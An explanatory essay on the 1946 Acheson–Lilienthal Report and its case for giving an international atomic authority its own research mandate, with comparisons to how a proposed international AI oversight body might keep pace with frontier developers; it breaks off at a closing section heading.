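# Keeping an international control body at the technical frontier through its own research

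## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

Governments that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually assign an organization to check compliance. Its inspectors can catch only the cheating they recognize. People who know the technology better than the inspectors may reach the forbidden result by a method the inspectors have never heard of, and an inspector could walk through the building without noticing. More rights of entry do not solve this problem, because the inspectors lack knowledge, and in a young field they will fall further behind each year unless they have some way of keeping up.

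In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international agency that would own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, also had the agency do leading research, including research on atomic explosives, because they thought a body that only policed others would soon know too little to spot a violation. The document is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the two groups behind it.

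### Who wrote the report, and how

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single country could keep a monopoly on them. They called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union agreed to the commission at a conference in Moscow in December, and on 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. The United States then needed a position to present to the commission.

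Secretary of State James Byrnes had already appointed a committee on 7 January, chaired by Under Secretary Dean Acheson. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had both advised the President on science and the bomb; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them for a fairly narrow study of the controls and safeguards that would protect the US government in the coming talks. At their first meeting, a week later, they decided that they could not consider safeguards apart from the plan those safeguards were to serve, and that the UN commission would expect the American delegate to propose one.

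On 23 January they appointed a Board of Consultants to do the work. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. Harry Winne was the General Electric vice president in charge of engineering policy, and Charles Thomas was vice president and technical director of the chemical company Monsanto. The Nuclear Museum describes Winne as a Manhattan Project veteran and Thomas as a plutonium chemist. The fifth member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project developed the bomb. Four of the five came from the management of large technical enterprises, which may help explain why the agency the board designed looks more like an operating company than an inspectorate.

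By their own account, the consultants spent more than seven weeks almost entirely on this work. They toured Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had its uranium plants. They spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. Their views were far apart at first, and they expected only to list some alternatives, with their strengths and limits, and recommend none. Like most people who thought about the subject, they began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but they finished with a unanimous plan of a quite different kind. Acheson's committee saw a first draft about ten days before the end, argued it through with them and received two revisions. The consultants signed the final version on 16 March, and Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes the next day. Byrnes published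 it later that month as a basis for public discussion and said it was not a statement of policy.

Historians give Oppenheimer the most credit for the plan, which put researchers at the centre of arms control. He was the only consultant on the board who had run a weapons laboratory. According to *Negotiating International Control*, an official history by the US Department of Energy, the board followed his lead in making an international authority the centre of the plan. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, names him as the primary author.

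### Uranium 235, plutonium, and why peaceful and military work overlap

The nucleus of a very heavy atom can split when struck by a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Engineers can hold the reaction steady and draw heat from it, or let it grow fast enough to explode. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, can also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Barnard and colleagues relied heavily on this need for uranium, because it meant that anyone who wanted a bomb had to begin with the same ore.

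Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ slightly in weight. Fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium 235, the isotope that splits readily, and nearly all the rest are uranium 238. A uranium bomb needs material that is mostly uranium 235. Enrichment plants, called separation plants in 1946, produce this material by exploiting the small difference in weight between the isotopes. The plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power.

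Plutonium is a second material that can be used to make a bomb. This element hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. Uranium 238 in the reactor absorbs some of the neutrons and turns, in a few steps, into plutonium. A chemical plant can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel because plutonium and uranium, unlike the isotopes of uranium, are different elements. The Manhattan Project did this at Hanford, in Washington State. The consultants often called reactors "piles", a term no longer in use.

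Almost all of the steps in making a bomb also serve a power station. Both use the same ore, refined into the same metal. An enrichment plant can supply either, and a reactor that raises steam for a turbine may also be making plutonium. Only the last steps, now called weaponization, are unmistakably military, because they turn fissile material (uranium 235 or plutonium) into a working nuclear explosive. The consultants described the peaceful and military developments as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If a country had promised not to build bombs but kept its mines and reactors, its neighbours would have had little assurance beyond the promise itself.

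Nobody on the board wanted to solve this by giving up atomic energy. An earlier panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer had told the government that working power reactors could exist within a few years. The panel expected even more from radioactive materials as research tools, and hoped they might help treat cancer. The board also thought it had a safe technical means of sharing these benefits. If the producer of uranium 235 or plutonium mixes in a "denaturant", the material will still run a reactor but will not work in any bomb design known in 1946, unless someone removes the denaturant in a fairly complex plant. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it. They admitted, though, that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable, so somebody had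 to know enough to notice if the border between safe and dangerous work moved.

### What the board proposed

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved, as it stood or after subtle alterations, one of the three main problems of making an atomic weapon: getting the raw materials, producing enough uranium 235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making a weapon out of them. It proposed to transfer all such activities from governments and companies to one international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would belong to the United Nations but have its own charter. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The rest would stay in national hands, under licence where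 needed: scientific and medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power stations running on denatured fuel leased from the Authority. Anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would break the agreement, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

The Authority would have been a very large organization. The consultants estimated that for every kilowatt from a licensed power reactor, the Authority's own reactors would have to generate about one more while making the fuel. If atomic power had grown, the Authority would have produced roughly half of it.

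The Authority was to take over in stages, and the United States was to give up its secrets in stages too. Other governments would first receive the information they needed to judge whether the plan could work. Most of the remaining science would follow when the Authority came into existence, and the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. Knowledge of how to build the bomb would come last, once the Authority was prepared to take on explosives research. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years. The members doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could move that fast, and they recommended the plan despite this risk.

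The Acheson-Lilienthal Report became the basis of the official American proposal, the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union would not accept it, the negotiations failed, and no version of the proposed Atomic Development Authority was ever created.

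### Research mandates, the technical frontier and AI

The consultants gave the Authority a research mandate, meaning a legal duty and budget to do its own research in addition to inspecting others. They wanted it to stay at the technical frontier, the most advanced knowledge and capability that anyone has in a field at a given time. A research mandate does not guarantee this, because an agency with laboratories and a budget can still lag if the money is short or the best people work elsewhere.

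The rise of artificial intelligence has brought people back to the 1946 plan. Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing it line by line, adjusting a very large number of internal values until the model performs well on a mass of examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and a frontier model needs a great deal of it, from specialized chips that fill large data centres. An international AI body, an intergovernmental organization that would oversee advanced AI, so far exists only in proposals.

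Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years around the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They chose this period because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the United States considered giving up its nuclear monopoly. They also list many ways in which the comparison fails. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI is already used across the economy, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. Outsiders can more easily verify nuclear developments such as bomb tests, and a supply chain that begins with uranium seems easier to control without disrupting other industries. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious, whereas the accident risks from AI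 can seem subtle or far-fetched.

For a research mandate, the most important difference may be that private companies own AI technology. In 1946 one government held the plants and most of the practical know-how, and it could have handed them over. The Authority would have started at the technical frontier and needed only to stay there. An AI body would have to catch up with the companies unless governments compelled them to share what they know. The Authority would also have had a monopoly, so its explosives research would have replaced national research. An AI body without such a monopoly would do its research alongside the companies, and if it built frontier models, it would be one more developer in the race.

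The question for AI is whether an international body could do enough research of its own to understand the systems it oversees without making matters worse. If it cannot hire the researchers, pay for the compute or get access to the companies' models, its inspectors will be in the position that the 1946 consultants feared, looking for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. If it does keep up, its scientists' methods might leak, or its research might spur companies and governments to go faster.

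## Why the report rejected an authority that only inspects

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains in Section I why the Board of Consultants rejected the obvious plan in 1946, which was to leave atomic energy with governments, forbid them to make bombs, and send international inspectors to check. The Board had started from inspection, but concluded unanimously that a ban policed only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". Acheson's committee agreed that a merely police-like agency held out little hope. One of its members, Vannevar Bush, had drafted something close to the rejected plan in autumn 1945. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific and technical information, his plan relied on international inspectors to verify that nobody diverted stocks of fissionable material to weapons.

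Some of their reasons were technical and some were political, and they thought the political ones mattered more.

### Lawful and unlawful work look alike

Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so an inspector in a reactor hall would see the same machinery and readings whatever the government meant to do with the plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material from the mine to the finished metal, along every route to a bomb, because a gap at any stage would let a government divert some of it.

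The consultants owed much of this analysis to a technical committee on inspection. The Manhattan District, the army command in charge of the Manhattan Project, had set it up under the chemical engineer Manson Benedict, and its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison. Barnard and colleagues discussed the problem with the committee, read many of its reports, and wrote that they would have been much slower to understand the situation without it. They concluded from this work that every stage needs some control, and that no single checkpoint is reliable enough on its own. The agency needs a large staff, highly qualified in many specialities, and has to do its own research and development. Its people also have to know the plants as thoroughly as the operators do, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Any plant loses some material in pipes, filters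 and waste, and only someone who knows how much it normally loses can tell theft from leakage.

The consultants thought an agency that only inspected could not meet these requirements for long. Its staff would learn of new science late, and a cheat would hide the discoveries he meant to use. In a later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they gave the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge as an example. A secret copy of plants that size ought to have been easy to find, but the consultants warned that no law of nature required them to be so big. They were right, because gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, now do the same work in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the electricity.

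The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reached a similar view in a top-secret memorandum of early 1946, *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission on Atomic Energy*. They could not yet see any realistic system of inspection that would stop a capable country from making bombs. They thought inspectors could do fairly well only if they fully understood the manufacturing processes, and even then a government might divert material gradually without the inspectors noticing. The Chiefs' planners had consulted the general commanding the Manhattan District, which had also set up Benedict's committee, so the Chiefs' agreement with the board is not quite independent evidence.

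### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

Oak Ridge enriched some of its uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules that contain uranium 235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more easily, so the gas becomes a little richer in uranium 235 at each barrier. The consultants cited an estimate that one such plant, if a national government ran it, would need 300 inspectors to have any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors would audit the accounts, read the instruments and check individuals of any rank. The consultants thought it especially important to track where scientists and many technologists were working, and probably students as well.

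The report does not say who made the estimate and gives no supporting calculation. Benedict's committee is the likely source. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude for one unusually sensitive kind of plant, but a country with an atomic industry would also have mines, refineries, reactors and chemical works that needed inspectors. The inspectors would have to be experts, and in 1946 most people with an operator's knowledge of diffusion plants were working as operators.

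### Who would take the job

The consultants doubted that the agency could recruit these experts, because people good enough to do the work would have better things to do. The work would consist mostly of policing, auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and the consultants called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate" to such a large and dreary task.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the other half of the argument, about how to attract good people, in Section II, Chapter III. The consultants wrote that a purely negative job might draw the sort of man who had once joined the prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol between 1920 and 1933. Readers in 1946 probably remembered how many of those agents took bribes, though the consultants did not mention it. They contrasted the squads with the airlines, which had attracted able young staff because air transport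 was growing and offered them a future. Atomic energy could have the same appeal, but only for an agency that developed it as well as policing it. The consultants thought that nobody could suppress the desire to know more about the atom, so the agency should use that desire as a jiu-jitsu wrestler uses his opponent's force.

The consultants were arguing from analogy and had no data on who applies for inspection jobs. But they had hired and managed engineers and scientists, so their judgement of what such people will put up with deserves some weight. They had also enjoyed building things themselves, and may have underrated how much the chance to prevent a war would attract people to inspection.

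### Foreigners in the factories

Inspection on this scale would have put large numbers of foreigners, with special privileges and immunities, inside a country's mines and factories, where they would question managers and workers and see at least some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else, and they thought the hostility would wear down the inspectors' morale and loyalty. The Joint Chiefs agreed that foreign inspectors in American plants would violate accepted ideas about patents and trade secrets. They added that no great power was likely to trust reports from inspectors of other nationalities, which means even a correct finding might not be believed.

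The Soviet Union would have been the hardest country to inspect. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who wrote that between 1946 and 1954 it was virtually impossible for a foreigner to enter unless he was a diplomat or a Communist.

The consultants also worried about constant inspection because each visit would suggest that the host government might be lying. They thought that foreign ministries and general staffs might tolerate this among themselves, but that inspectors questioning ordinary citizens would cause trouble at home as well as abroad. Sooner or later an official would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it. A plant manager who barred the door in anger would look much like a government with something to hide, so such incidents would create suspicion even where nobody was cheating.

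### Rivalry between nations

The consultants called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". They expected even countries that had signed the ban in good faith to be tempted to break it, because a government that suspects its neighbour of secret work has a strong reason to start its own. Countries would also compete through legal activity. Rich uranium deposits occur in only a few places, and the consultants thought the struggle over them would be far more intense than the existing one over oil. Each country would build up its industry partly with war in mind. The Joint Chiefs judged that any country producing atomic energy for industry would be close to having the bomb, so a treaty that allowed such production would have let every signatory lawfully reach that point and watch its rivals do the same.

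The consultants wrote that no amount of ingenuity or technical competence could make inspection work under that pressure. The Authority's monopoly was meant to remove the pressure. It would also make any mine or plutonium reactor in other hands a "red light" in itself.

### What inspection was still for

The consultants kept inspection in their plan, calling it "a component, and a vital one" of any system of safeguards. They said they aimed to find the other measures that would make it limited and simple enough to work. The plan required large-scale inspection only for the control of raw materials. Inspectors would also do research, so they could give useful advice to the operators of the national power stations they checked, which might make their visits less unwelcome.

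Others thought the board still undervalued inspection. Wu writes that Conant and Groves told the consultants they had understated the need for it and described it too negatively, and that Conant insisted on freedom of access for inspectors. Lilienthal readily agreed to changes, and the emphatic sentence about a vital component may be one of them, though the general tone stayed negative. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, preferred more inspection to international ownership. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men never resolved the disagreement.

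### Which step the conclusion rests on

The consultants described three different difficulties as the most important. They wrote that the "decisive consideration" was that an inspection-only agency cannot meet the technical requirements, but they also described the human factors as more important than the technical ones and treated rivalry as the central problem. To weigh these difficulties, it helps to ask how much of the case would remain if each one went away.

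Even if the agency had no trouble with staff, and 300 devoted experts watched every plant and measured the plutonium to the gram, the government would still own the plutonium. It could expel the inspectors one morning and start making bombs, and the rest of the world would learn of the danger only when the material was already in the wrong hands. Section II of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists six criteria for an adequate plan, and one of them is a danger signal that comes early enough for other countries to act. Even perfect inspection of national plants cannot meet that criterion if the plants are lawful until the government expels the inspectors.

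If atomic energy had no peaceful use, a treaty could ban the whole field. Oppenheimer (1946) considered nearly this case in *Atomic Explosives*, an article for chemists published that May. He conceded that inspection alone might conceivably work if every country gave up mining and refining uranium, but he doubted it because he did not think the inspectors would have the motivation, skill or endurance for a job he called "dreary, sterile, and repressive". Once countries were free to explore the benefits of atomic energy, he thought inspection alone became plainly unworkable.

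The report rejected inspection alone mainly because peaceful and military work overlap, and nations would own the plants where they do. Rivalry between nations gives reason to expect that some government would take advantage of this. The shortage of good inspectors, the friction and the large numbers involved would add to the system's weakness but do not cause it.

The worries about ignorance and recruitment suggest that a control agency should do research and offer constructive work, but an inspectorate with good laboratories could do both without owning any mines. The consultants tied research to international ownership because they thought the agency's staff would learn by doing. They wrote that unless the agency designed and ran reactors or prospected for ore, its staff would lack the knowledge and the sensitivity to new developments that the job required. They may be right about how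 experts stay expert, but someone could accept the need for research and still reject international ownership. Similarly, a proposal for an international AI body can include a research mandate without having the body take over companies' data centres.

The rivalry argument also counts against international ownership, because if fear between nations is strong enough to defeat any system of inspection, it is probably strong enough to stop them handing their mines and reactors to an international agency. The consultants left it to the negotiators to win other governments' agreement, and the Soviet Union refused. Even a working Authority would have needed governments willing to act on its warnings. The Joint Chiefs thought sanctions as vital as inspection and doubted that the United Nations could impose them, because of the veto. In a memorandum on a talk with Oppenheimer on 5 April 1946, Hancock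 recalled that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had still not prepared. He called the willingness to act the crux of the issue.

### What was special to 1946

The board's remedy depended on uranium. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if someone might soon get atomic energy from clay or iron. In *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, his April testimony to a UN committee, Oppenheimer (1947) put great weight on control of the material itself. He thought it pointless to forbid people to think about atomic explosives, but believed that rules tied to the location of the nuclear fuel were enforceable "if anything is". The consultants also believed that a secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too vast to hide. The board's objections to inspection would still apply to a technology without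 a scarce ingredient or a conspicuous factory, but the red light would not be available as a remedy.

Some of the board's other premises reflected the conditions of 1946. Verification then meant having inspectors in the plant. A year later, Oppenheimer told the UN committee that someone still needed to find out whether radioactivity could reveal a secret plant, or whether a distant bomb test could be detected reliably. The board relied on denaturing to make national power stations safe, and Wu points out that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. Atomic bombs also require unusually strict inspection. The Joint Chiefs wrote that even a 99 per cent effective inspection system would guarantee nothing, because a few bombs could kill millions of people. Where a single violation does less damage, an imperfect inspectorate may be good enough. Governments later built a system much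 like the one the board had rejected, with national plants and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that system's record is a better test of the board's argument than anything written in 1946.

The overlap between harmless and harmful work carries over to other technologies. It is at least as close in AI, where a model that finds flaws in a company's software for its owners can also find them for a thief. Inspectors of any fast-moving field need to know roughly what the operators know, and those who only inspect will tend to learn it late. The recruitment argument carries over less well, because it depended on the Authority being the only employer for some of the most interesting work, such as designing plutonium reactors. An AI researcher who wants to build new models can already do so at a company, so an international body that let its staff do research would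 only match what companies already offer.

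## What the Authority's own research was meant to achieve

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the Authority had to be "in the very forefront of technical competence" in atomic energy, because the consultants feared that a mere police agency would fall behind. It also said the agency had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone who might try to evade it. Even a very good agency would fail that test if one secret laboratory was ahead of it.

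In April 1947 Oppenheimer guessed before a UN committee that a flourishing Authority might employ ten per cent of the world's physicists and chemists, and five per cent of its chemical and mining engineers. About half a dozen large laboratories, modelled on wartime and industrial ones, would do the main work. He wanted to keep pure science mostly apart from them, because scientists and engineers tend to look down on each other. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi, somewhat horrified, had told him at Los Alamos, "The people here are actually interested in developing atomic weapons."

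The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly on explosives research but to encourage universities, companies and governments to do research in other subjects. Oppenheimer would have extended the monopoly to the development of reactors that use large amounts of fissile material and perhaps to the study of radioactive poisons. In most subjects the Authority would have been one research organization among many, and its research would have had to be good enough to keep it at the technical frontier.

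### Recognizing new routes to a bomb

A new enrichment process that fitted into a warehouse and ran on an ordinary power supply would get past inspectors looking for another Oak Ridge. With that possibility in mind, the consultants wrote that the people responsible for preventing atomic war must be the "first to know and to exploit technical advances". By exploiting an advance, and so building and running a plant of the new kind, the agency would learn what the operators of such a plant have to buy, how much power it draws and what it looks like from the road.

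The consultants applied the same reasoning to ore. The Authority would survey the world's deposits continuously and look for ways to recover uranium from material that contains very little of it. If such a method became cheap, a secret mine could be in many more places. They expected the surveys to make the Authority better informed about uranium than any single country, and better able than any force of inspectors to work out where illegal mining might happen. They hoped its geologists would need less access as they ruled regions out, but wanted the Authority to keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge gave it a reason.

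In a chapter on whether present knowledge was adequate, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a control system could rest for a decade or two on "firm anchor points", above all the unique role of uranium. It rejected two popular views: that the bomb rested on a few fixed secrets, and that the field was changing too fast for anyone to plan. It considered new discoveries more likely to be clever applications of known facts than contradictions of them. The Authority's research was meant to catch the discoveries that did contradict them.

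Nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei such as hydrogen, was the obvious candidate for an exception. The consultants had ruled it out on earth for the foreseeable future. A year later Oppenheimer told the committee that someone brought him a fusion scheme every month or so. He said none of them would work, but he knew of no law of nature against fusion, so he wanted the agency to be free to explore any scheme that nobody could prove unsound on paper. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952. The device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so the consultants' anchor point held, and control of uranium would still have covered the new weapon.

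### Redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work

The consultants knew that their list of dangerous activities would go out of date. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the line between dangerous and safe work "will not stay fixed". It could move in either direction, and they thought no control agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining it.

The line between safe and dangerous installations depended on bomb design. The consultants counted an installation as safe if its fissile material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, and if it did not make large quantities of better material. Applying that rule required knowing how little material a bomb could use and how impure that material could be. A design that worked with half as much, or with fuel that everyone had thought useless for weapons, would make some licensed reactors dangerous without any change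 to the reactors themselves.

The State Department released the plan on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks the public learned how uncertain the line was. After readers began to argue about denaturing, General Groves assembled twelve scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board. The department issued their statement on 9 April, and it now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They wrote that for some materials denaturing would not rule out a bomb, though it would make the bomb much less effective. Removing the denaturant would probably take one to three years if a country had to build the plant first. If the plant was ready, it might take only months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay without good evidence that no such plant existed.

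The board had written that denatured material could not be used to make "effective" explosives by any known method. The two statements agree if "effective" is read strictly, but a reader in March could easily have taken the material to be harmless. In 1947 Oppenheimer went further and said that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any of his American colleagues could tell how useful denaturants would be, even though the national power stations were to run on denatured fuel.

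Redrawing the line between safe and dangerous activities was also a legal problem. In a later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants proposed that the charter define the clear cases on both sides and provide a way to reclassify an activity when new knowledge required it. They expected hard questions about which changes the member governments would have to approve, which could go to a body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could make alone. They also left open how the Authority could take back an activity it had left to a country as safe, after a discovery had shown it to be dangerous. By then the country might have built power stations around it, and the Authority's scientists could demonstrate the danger but could not make the government give up the activity.

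### Plants that make cheating easy to detect

Because the Authority would design the dangerous plants as well as guard them, it could make them easy to guard. An outside inspector has to accept a plant as the owner built it, even if its pipes and tanks make the accounts hard to balance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* attached great weight to combining development and control at the planning stage. It suggested that the Authority might leave some ore deposits in the ground because nobody could audit the mining properly, choose one enrichment method over another because it was easier to control, and consider a region's politics before building there.

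The Authority would also influence the design of reactors it did not own. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice. For power stations, the consultants wanted no place in the reactor where an operator could insert uranium or thorium, because neutrons would turn either into new explosive material. They suggested making the iron or lead in the structure impossible to remove, so nobody could secretly replace it with uranium. Only people who understand reactors as well as the operators do can judge whether such a precaution works. The consultants expected it to be several years before the Authority had enough fuel to license power reactors, and they wanted it to use that time to learn which designs were safe.

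This is probably the most convincing use of the research mandate, because nobody has to guess what a cheat is thinking. But it requires the Authority to own the plants or have a strong power to license them. An agency that arrived after the plants were running could only recommend a better layout, which the owner could refuse.

### Researchers who also inspect

The consultants wanted much of the inspection to be hard to recognize as inspection. The Authority would occasionally send its own scientists to licensed research reactors "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors". Engineers would visit power stations frequently, and their main purpose might well be to give the operators technical help. Their right to enter would come from the licence and from the lease on the fuel, which the Authority would still own. The consultants expected these visitors to know far more than the people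 they inspected, and believed that this kind of inspection would be far more effective than any direct attempt.

An operator with a technical problem has a reason to show the adviser what is really happening in the plant, and the adviser spends days looking at the equipment instead of the accounts. The consultants offered no evidence that this arrangement works, and they did not discuss the obvious danger that an engineer who has helped a plant for years may like its staff, have a stake in its success and be slow to suspect it. Banks and their auditors have a similar problem. The adviser's superior knowledge was not guaranteed either, since national laboratories would be free to study most of the same questions and hire the same people.

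The consultants also thought the Authority would learn a lot by being present. It would place laboratories in various parts of the world, exchange staff with national and private institutions, and run mines and plants in many countries, so its people would hear what others were working on. The consultants gave the example of electric power, which a secret enrichment plant of the 1946 type would need in large amounts. The Authority would produce power and license power stations, so it could find out where electricity was going. They warned against overrating these contacts but believed that seriously cultivating them would greatly reduce the chance of a technical development that the Authority did not know about.

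Oppenheimer put more weight on openness than on listening. He wanted complete openness between the Authority's laboratories and all others, including on atomic explosives, because he thought knowledge of them would be more dangerous if only a few people had it. Such openness might have spread the means of making bombs, but it would also have helped detection by letting a far larger group of informed people notice when something was wrong.

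### Research on atomic explosives

Barnard and colleagues listed "research and development in atomic explosives" as too dangerous for nations to carry out, along with mining, enrichment and the production of plutonium. The research produces no ore or fissile material, but it met their definition of a dangerous activity because it helps to turn those materials into a weapon.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the study of atomic weapons to the Authority after ruling out the alternatives. It describes the art of atomic weapons as in its infancy and the consultants who drafted the report as "quite ignorant of the possibilities". It treats ignorance about so destructive a weapon as a danger in itself. A ban on further study by every country and the Authority would prolong that ignorance, and the report expects such a ban to be hard to enforce. It does not leave the work to national governments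 because competition between them was what the consultants most feared. The argument takes only a few sentences, and the passage does not explain why ignorance was so dangerous.

They came closer to an explanation when they described the Authority's functions. They were not sure that all the important discoveries about explosives had been made. They thought the Authority could tell where to draw the line between dangerous and safe work only if it remained "the best informed agency." If some material other than uranium and thorium proved usable in a bomb, they wanted the Authority to know first, so that it could extend the safeguards to it. They thought the research might have useful by-products for peaceful work, but said this was not its main purpose.

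Oppenheimer gave the fullest account of what the research would consist of. He separated questions that bear on security from those hardly worth studying except for war, such as fuses, ways to deliver a bomb and small savings in material. He thought that even a peaceful world might need to study which materials can explode, how to assemble them and what happens in the explosion. He did not see how anyone could feel confident in a system of security that left such questions open when experiments could answer them.

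He also thought that people made too much of the subject. One or two laboratories would probably be enough, and they would try, among other things, to make a denatured material explode. The Authority might go a decade with no ideas worth testing and no interest in making bombs five per cent more efficient. He wanted the charter to allow the Authority to do the research and to forbid it to governments, who could use the results only for war.

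Some people hoped that atomic explosions would have peaceful uses. In his 1946 article on atomic explosives, Oppenheimer mentioned talk of blasting polar ice and of controlling tornadoes, earthquakes and eruptions. By 1947 he was not very hopeful about such uses, though he was reluctant to rule them out for good.

### Access to suspected sites

The Authority would have a right to enter some places because it was surveying them for ore or had leased them fuel, but a secret plant would most likely be somewhere else. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a place it had no right to enter, it should present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a closer look, to an international body such as the International Court. If the Court found the reasons adequate, it might ask the government concerned to let the Authority's representatives in.

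The consultants liked this procedure because it would interfere with national sovereignty only in particular cases and for stated reasons. They called it one possible approach and admitted that it raised many questions. One is what the Authority would do if the government refused, since the Court could only make a request. Another is delay, because a government that knew of the hearing would have time to move equipment and clean up.

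Under this procedure, the Authority's staff would need their expertise to persuade judges who were not physicists that an unexplained demand for electricity, or a purchase of unusual equipment, pointed to a forbidden plant and not to an aluminium works. A weak case would embarrass the Authority and make the next one harder to win. Experience of running enrichment plants and reactors would help the staff much more than knowledge of how bombs work, unless the suspected site was a weapons laboratory.

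### What bomb research adds to detection

The consultants gave two explanations of how the Authority would catch a cheat. In one, it would know more than the cheat and so would recognize what he was doing. In the other, it would hardly need to know anything, because any unauthorized mine or reactor would itself be a warning sign. They wrote that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all than to find out whether someone is running a lawful one unlawfully. They also believed that a whole secret programme would be too vast to hide, but in the chapter on scientific knowledge they claimed only that measures could reduce the danger of concealment.

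If the second explanation is right, bomb research adds very little to the search. A geologist can find an illegal mine, and an engineer who has run a reactor can recognize one by its heat and cooling water. People who have built an enrichment plant are best able to spot another. Inspectors need weapons knowledge only to detect weaponization, which can take place in a few ordinary buildings. The plan did not depend on finding those buildings, because no one can make a bomb in them without fissile material.

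The order of the work also suggests that the consultants believed detection could work without bomb research, since they would hardly have accepted that order otherwise. Control of raw materials was to come first, along with laboratories for nuclear physics. According to the chapter on the transition in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the charter might put off research on explosives to "a late date", and the United States would keep its weapons secrets until then. The Authority might therefore have looked for illegal mines for years without knowing how to make a bomb. The schedule does not prove that the consultants thought the research unimportant, because the United States had an obvious political reason to keep its most sensitive secret until the end.

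Explosives research is needed to decide which plants should be illegal, because that depends on which materials explode, in what quantity and at what purity. The two explanations are compatible because the Authority would use its bomb research to write the list of unlawful plants and mostly other kinds of knowledge to enforce it.

The Authority could also have managed with less research if the rule had been stricter. It could have treated all plutonium and all enriched uranium as dangerous, denatured or not, and run every power station itself. Then it would not have mattered much whether denatured fuel could explode. The consultants rejected a complete monopoly because they thought nations would find it hard to live under and might withdraw their support. They accepted a more precise line that let countries run their own power stations, but the Authority needed more knowledge to maintain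 it, including knowledge from bomb research.

Later events support them on this point. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, which has a higher proportion than bomb plutonium of an isotope that makes weapons harder to design. The test was close to the experiment Oppenheimer had wanted an international laboratory to do. The US government did not publish the result until 1977, so for fifteen years most other governments had to judge the safety of such fuel without it.

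AI regulators face a similar choice. They can decide which models to control by the amount of compute used in training, which they can measure without understanding the models very well. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. An international AI body could lower the threshold and catch many harmless models, or it could study what models can do and set the limit more accurately. Studying them requires a research mandate, although testing models may serve the purpose as well as building them.

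### Would the Authority learn what a secret team had found?

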